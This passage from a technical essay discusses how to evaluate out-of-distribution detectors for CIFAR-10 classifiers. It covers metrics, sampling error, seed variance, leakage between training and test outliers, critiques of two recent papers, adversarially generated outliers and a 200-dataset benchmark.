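The false-alarm part uses attacked or corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10-C, which *VOLTA* also uses, applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The useful figure is the share of correctly classified images that the detector rejects.

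### How to report the results

Every outlier dataset should have its own row, and no average should combine noise with natural images. In the 2020 comparison, ACET's average was better than the plain model's with noise included and worse without it. An average over natural datasets alone is less misleading, but it should accompany the separate results.

A test suite should report FPR95 alongside AUROC and state which convention it uses for FPR95. In this suite, FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the share of in-distribution images that it wrongly flags.

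*ICONIC-444* argues that rejecting 5% of good items is too costly in practice, so it also reports FPR99, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold keeps 99% of good items. Some detectors rank differently under the two measures. Averaged over near outliers, OpenMax had a lower FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score (44% against 48%) but a higher FPR99 (80% against 68%). With 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the FPR99 threshold depends on only the 100 lowest scores, compared with 500 for FPR95, so FPR99 is noisier and better suited to larger datasets.

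The parameters used to generate synthetic images also matter. *Don't Collapse Your Features* draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas Liang and colleagues used 1. After clipping, about 32% of its values are exactly 0 or 1, roughly half the share in Liang and colleagues' images. Both papers call their images Gaussian noise, but the images differ in contrast and may get different scores.

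### Sampling error

A difference between two AUROCs may only reflect which test images the researchers happened to use. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC $A$ measured with $m$ outliers and $n$ in-distribution images:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random outliers both score below the same in-distribution image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random outlier scores below two in-distribution images. These expressions assume that the gap between each score and the maximum follows an exponential distribution, with smaller gaps for in-distribution images. This roughly matches softmax confidence, which is close to 100% for most CIFAR-10 images.

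For an AUROC of 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853 and $A^2$ is 0.81. With 10,000 in-distribution images and 10,000 outliers, the formula gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 9999 \times 0.0082 + 9999 \times 0.0426}{10^8}} \approx 0.0023$$

The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly ±0.4 points. With only 300 outliers, the number of classroom photographs that Augustin and colleagues used, the standard error rises to 1.2 points and the interval to ±2.3 points. More CIFAR-10 images would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty then comes from the outliers. With the 1,024 images that Augustin and colleagues attacked from each larger set, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

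When researchers test two models on the same images, the sampling errors partly cancel, so the difference between their scores is usually more precise than these figures suggest. Researchers can measure its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recomputes the difference on many random resamples of the test images.

The formula is a poor guide for uniform noise, because most of the uncertainty probably comes from training rather than the choice of images.

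### Training runs and recipes

In the five runs by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the noise score had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across random seeds. *Don't Collapse Your Features* also reports five runs of one detector, with standard deviations of 2.1 points on Gaussian noise, 1.3 on SVHN and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The score on noise varied most even though this detector had trained on noise.

The spread also depends on the detector. Over three CIFAR-10 runs, Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation on far outliers of 0.4 points for MSP and 15.5 for OpenGAN, a detector based on a generative adversarial network. So no single number of runs suits every test, but five is a practical minimum for this suite.

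These figures also help show whether chance could explain the 37-point noise gap between M0.5 and AT0.5. If each model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 18. The gap is about twice that, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The 12.6 figure comes from an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, and adversarially trained models may vary more or less.

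The suite should include a plain model with the same architecture and schedule as the adversarially trained one, to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other choices. Both should be trained with simple and with heavy data augmentation, using five seeds for each combination, for a total of 20 networks. Running several post-hoc detectors on each network requires no extra training. At least one detector should use distances between features, because on ImageNet the KNN detector's performance declined much less than MSP's as accuracy fell.

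Noise scores remain uncertain even when averaged over five seeds. With a standard deviation of 12.6 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 8 points, so two recipes would have to differ by about 16 points for the difference to be clear. On SVHN, where the standard deviation in the same experiment was 2.1 points, a difference of under 3 points would be enough. This is another reason to use noise as a check and rank models on photographs.

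### Keeping tuning and training outliers out of the test

A detector should be tuned on images that the test does not use. Zhang and colleagues tuned on outliers from Tiny ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, leaving the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the final test. For methods that train on outliers, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597.

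The first version of their benchmark allowed training and test outliers to share classes. They say this silently turned outlier detection into an ordinary classification problem, because the network had already learned what the test outliers looked like.

Using separate images from the same source for training and test outliers is a weaker safeguard, as the detectors trained on SVHN showed. Using separate classes is safer, although Tiny ImageNet and the 597 training classes both consist of ImageNet photographs and may look alike. The strictest suite would take its training outliers from a different collection than its test outliers.

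Synthetic images used to choose a model's settings cannot also serve as an independent test of that model. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably used uniform noise to choose their settings, which leaves smoothed noise, plain colours and camera faults available for independent tests.

### Two recent papers judged by these rules

*Don't Collapse Your Features* introduces GOEN, a CIFAR-10 detector that combines feature distances with the classifier's own uncertainty. Its headline result is an average AUROC of 94.8% over SVHN, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and Gaussian noise, compared with 89.7% for KNN, the next-best method. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, excludes the Gaussian noise.

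| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 subset | Gaussian noise | Average of three | Average without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOEN | 93.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| KNN | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| ODIN | 84.7 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| EpiNet | 87.8 | 84.7 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| Dropout sampling | 87.5 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.7 |

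Without noise, KNN falls from first to fifth among the methods GOEN was compared with, and the deep ensemble, which averages five networks, ranks first. GOEN still leads, but its final training stage used 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 noise images. Although these images were separate from the test images, only the CIFAR-100 subset tests GOEN on a source of outliers it was not trained on.

On that subset, GOEN beats the ensemble by three points. Its lead over KNN and ODIN is harder to interpret, because those detectors used a network with 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while GOEN's network reached 93.1%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, KNN scored 90.6% on near outliers using ResNet-18 models with 95.1% accuracy. The test images differ, but a better network might have closed much of the gap.

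The paper's main claim is that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, harms detection. Removing it raised the average AUROC by 1.2 points in a single run. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so two single runs could easily differ by 1.2 points by chance. The evidence on CIFAR-100 is stronger, since the gain was also 1.2 points but the standard deviation was only 0.4. Confirming the effect would require repeated runs without CenterLoss.

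The paper's text and table also disagree on whether training with SVHN helps. According to the text, using only noise, without SVHN, lowered the SVHN score from 91.6% to 89.1%. In the table, the SVHN score rose to 92.2%, and 89.1% is the CIFAR-100 score. The table therefore does not support the conclusion that the detector needed real outliers in training to recognise house numbers.

*VOLTA* follows better practice in one respect, because it reports results for each outlier set separately. But its main results table covers only CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100. In that table, VOLTA ranks fifth of ten methods by AUROC, with 80.2%, while the best method, a classifier based on hyperbolic geometry, reaches 86.1%. VOLTA does have the lowest calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

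The SVHN and noise results appear only in the text, and they are for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The text describes VOLTA's AUROC of 0.8468 on SVHN as "second only to" that of Taylor-Sensus, a method that penalises variation in the logits, which scored 0.8306. Since 0.8468 is higher, either the ranking or one of the numbers is wrong, and the table doesn't show which. According to the text, only two methods did better than VOLTA on uniform noise, but it gives no scores for the other methods.

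The significance tests have a similar problem. The text reports no significant difference in AUROC between VOLTA and the hyperbolic classifier, but the table shows a gap of 5.9 points, with standard deviations of 0.8 for both methods over three runs. For those figures, Welch's test, which the paper says it used, gives a $t$ value of about 9 and a $p$ value below 0.001.

VOLTA also starts from a network pre-trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, while the competing methods train a small network on CIFAR images alone. Its scores therefore reflect both the method and the extra data. Neither paper tests an adversarially trained model, so neither shows whether the 2020 noise failures persist in newer robust classifiers.

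### Outliers generated to fool the detector

Any fixed dataset contains only some of the house numbers that could be photographed. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for the house-number images that a detector handles worst. They start with a generator $g$, which turns a short list of values $z$ into an image. One version rotates, shifts, scales or shears a real SVHN image, and another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third uses StyleGAN2, an image-generating network trained on SVHN, to produce new house numbers from 64 values.

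The search then samples $z$ with a probability that favours high detection scores:

$$p(z) \propto e^{\,s(g(z))/T}$$

With a small temperature $T$, nearly all the probability falls on the images that the detector scores as most familiar. The search takes random steps through these images and keeps the highest-scoring one it finds. It uses only the scores, not their gradients, so it avoids the problem of flat regions, which can make gradient attacks on outliers fail. Like any attack, it may miss the true maximum.

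The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 detectors. ATOM trains adversarially on difficult outliers, and CSI combines several scores from a self-supervised network without training on outliers.

| Detector | Original SVHN | $l_\infty$ attack | Rotated or shifted | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
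| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |

The first four detectors differ by half a point on the original images but by 72 points on the generated ones. ATOM resists small perturbations almost perfectly, yet on generated house numbers it does no better than outlier exposure, which has no adversarial training. Robustness to small perturbations therefore did not extend to larger, more natural changes.

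CSI's lead did not carry over to celebrity faces. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, CSI's AUROC fell from 89.0% on the original faces to 48.4% on generated ones, while ATOM's fell from 99.8% to 77.1%. A harder search makes SVHN more informative, but tests on other kinds of images are still needed.

Generated outliers also need checking by eye. If the search distorts a digit until it resembles a ship, a classifier might be right to give "ship" some confidence. Rotation and recolouring are less risky because they start from a real house number. Generated outliers work best as a supplement, when several models have reached 99% on ordinary SVHN and the fixed test can no longer separate them.

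### Testing on 200 datasets

Another option is to use many more datasets. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, collected 200 public datasets, called Gbench, including medical images, satellite photographs, butterflies, faces and cracked surfaces. They ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 150 of them, and its AUROC ranged from about 57% to 100%. Two far datasets and two near ones can't represent that range, and a model that does well on SVHN could still do badly on many other kinds of image.

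Gbench is less useful for explaining why a model fails, because its datasets differ from CIFAR-10 in many ways at once. An average over them also depends on what people happened to upload. Checking 200 datasets for CIFAR-10 objects would take far more work than checking four. A researcher could use Gbench to look for unexpected weaknesses, then build a smaller controlled test for each one they find.

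Gbench is mainly meant to estimate AUROC when nobody has labelled which images are outliers. Zhang, Deng and Zheng split the detection scores into two groups, measure the distance between them, and use a regression fitted on 150 datasets to predict the AUROC on the other 50. The method relies on the observation that the scores of familiar images and outliers usually form two separate peaks. Its estimates could be wrong for the failures described here because some of the distances have no direction, so a classifier that is more confident on noise than on photographs might appear to separate them well. Labelled tests are still needed to catch an AUROC below 50%.

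### Which tests deserve the most weight

Noise images take seconds to generate, contain no hidden CIFAR objects, and can expose a serious problem before a slower evaluation begins. Real cameras also fail, and *ICONIC-444* shows that common detectors can miss simulated camera faults. But a broken camera is more likely to produce a black frame, missing rows or a corrupted file than independent uniform values for every pixel. Simulated camera faults are therefore a better guide to practical safety than uniform noise, which is mainly useful for diagnosis and for comparison with older papers.

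A test suite should emphasise near outliers because a classifier in use will often be given photographs of new objects taken in familiar conditions, and a simple filter based on colour or smoothness is least likely to help with these. The main comparison between models should therefore use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with SVHN and textures used to check whether an improvement extends to images that look different.

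Even near tests only roughly represent practical use. Recalcati and colleagues consider small, low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR unrepresentative of real applications. They also show why a class's absence from the training set can be a poor guide to whether a prediction is harmful. In their example, a classifier trained on scenes gave the label "mountain" to an ImageNet photograph of an alp. The image would normally count as an outlier because "alp" was not a training class, but most users would accept the label.

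*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that scores such as MSP measure how uncertain a classifier is between its known classes, not whether an image belongs to any of them. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the image contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Distance-based scores have a related problem, because an image can be far from the training data in feature space without being an outlier. According to the paper, larger models, more data and outlier exposure do not solve these problems, and generative models have their own limitations.

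The same problem can arise with CIFAR-10. A good classifier should be uncertain about a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog, even though the image belongs to a known class. A bear may resemble a dog more than any of the other nine classes, so high confidence in "dog" can be sensible for a classifier trained to choose among the ten. Adversarial training does not change that task, since it only trains the classifier to give the same label to slightly altered images.

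This objection limits what we can conclude from a good score, but high AUROCs on near outliers, such as those of Fort and colleagues, show that the scores still contain useful information. Confidently labeling uniform noise is also a fault under any interpretation.

The measure should depend on how the classifier will be used. If the goal is to withhold wrong labels, the suite should also report how well the score separates correct predictions from everything else, including mistakes on CIFAR-10 images. If the goal is to keep out out-of-distribution images, researchers should compare the classifier's score with a detector that does not use the classifier. An adversarially trained model with poor MSP results could still be safe behind such a detector if the detector passes the same tests.
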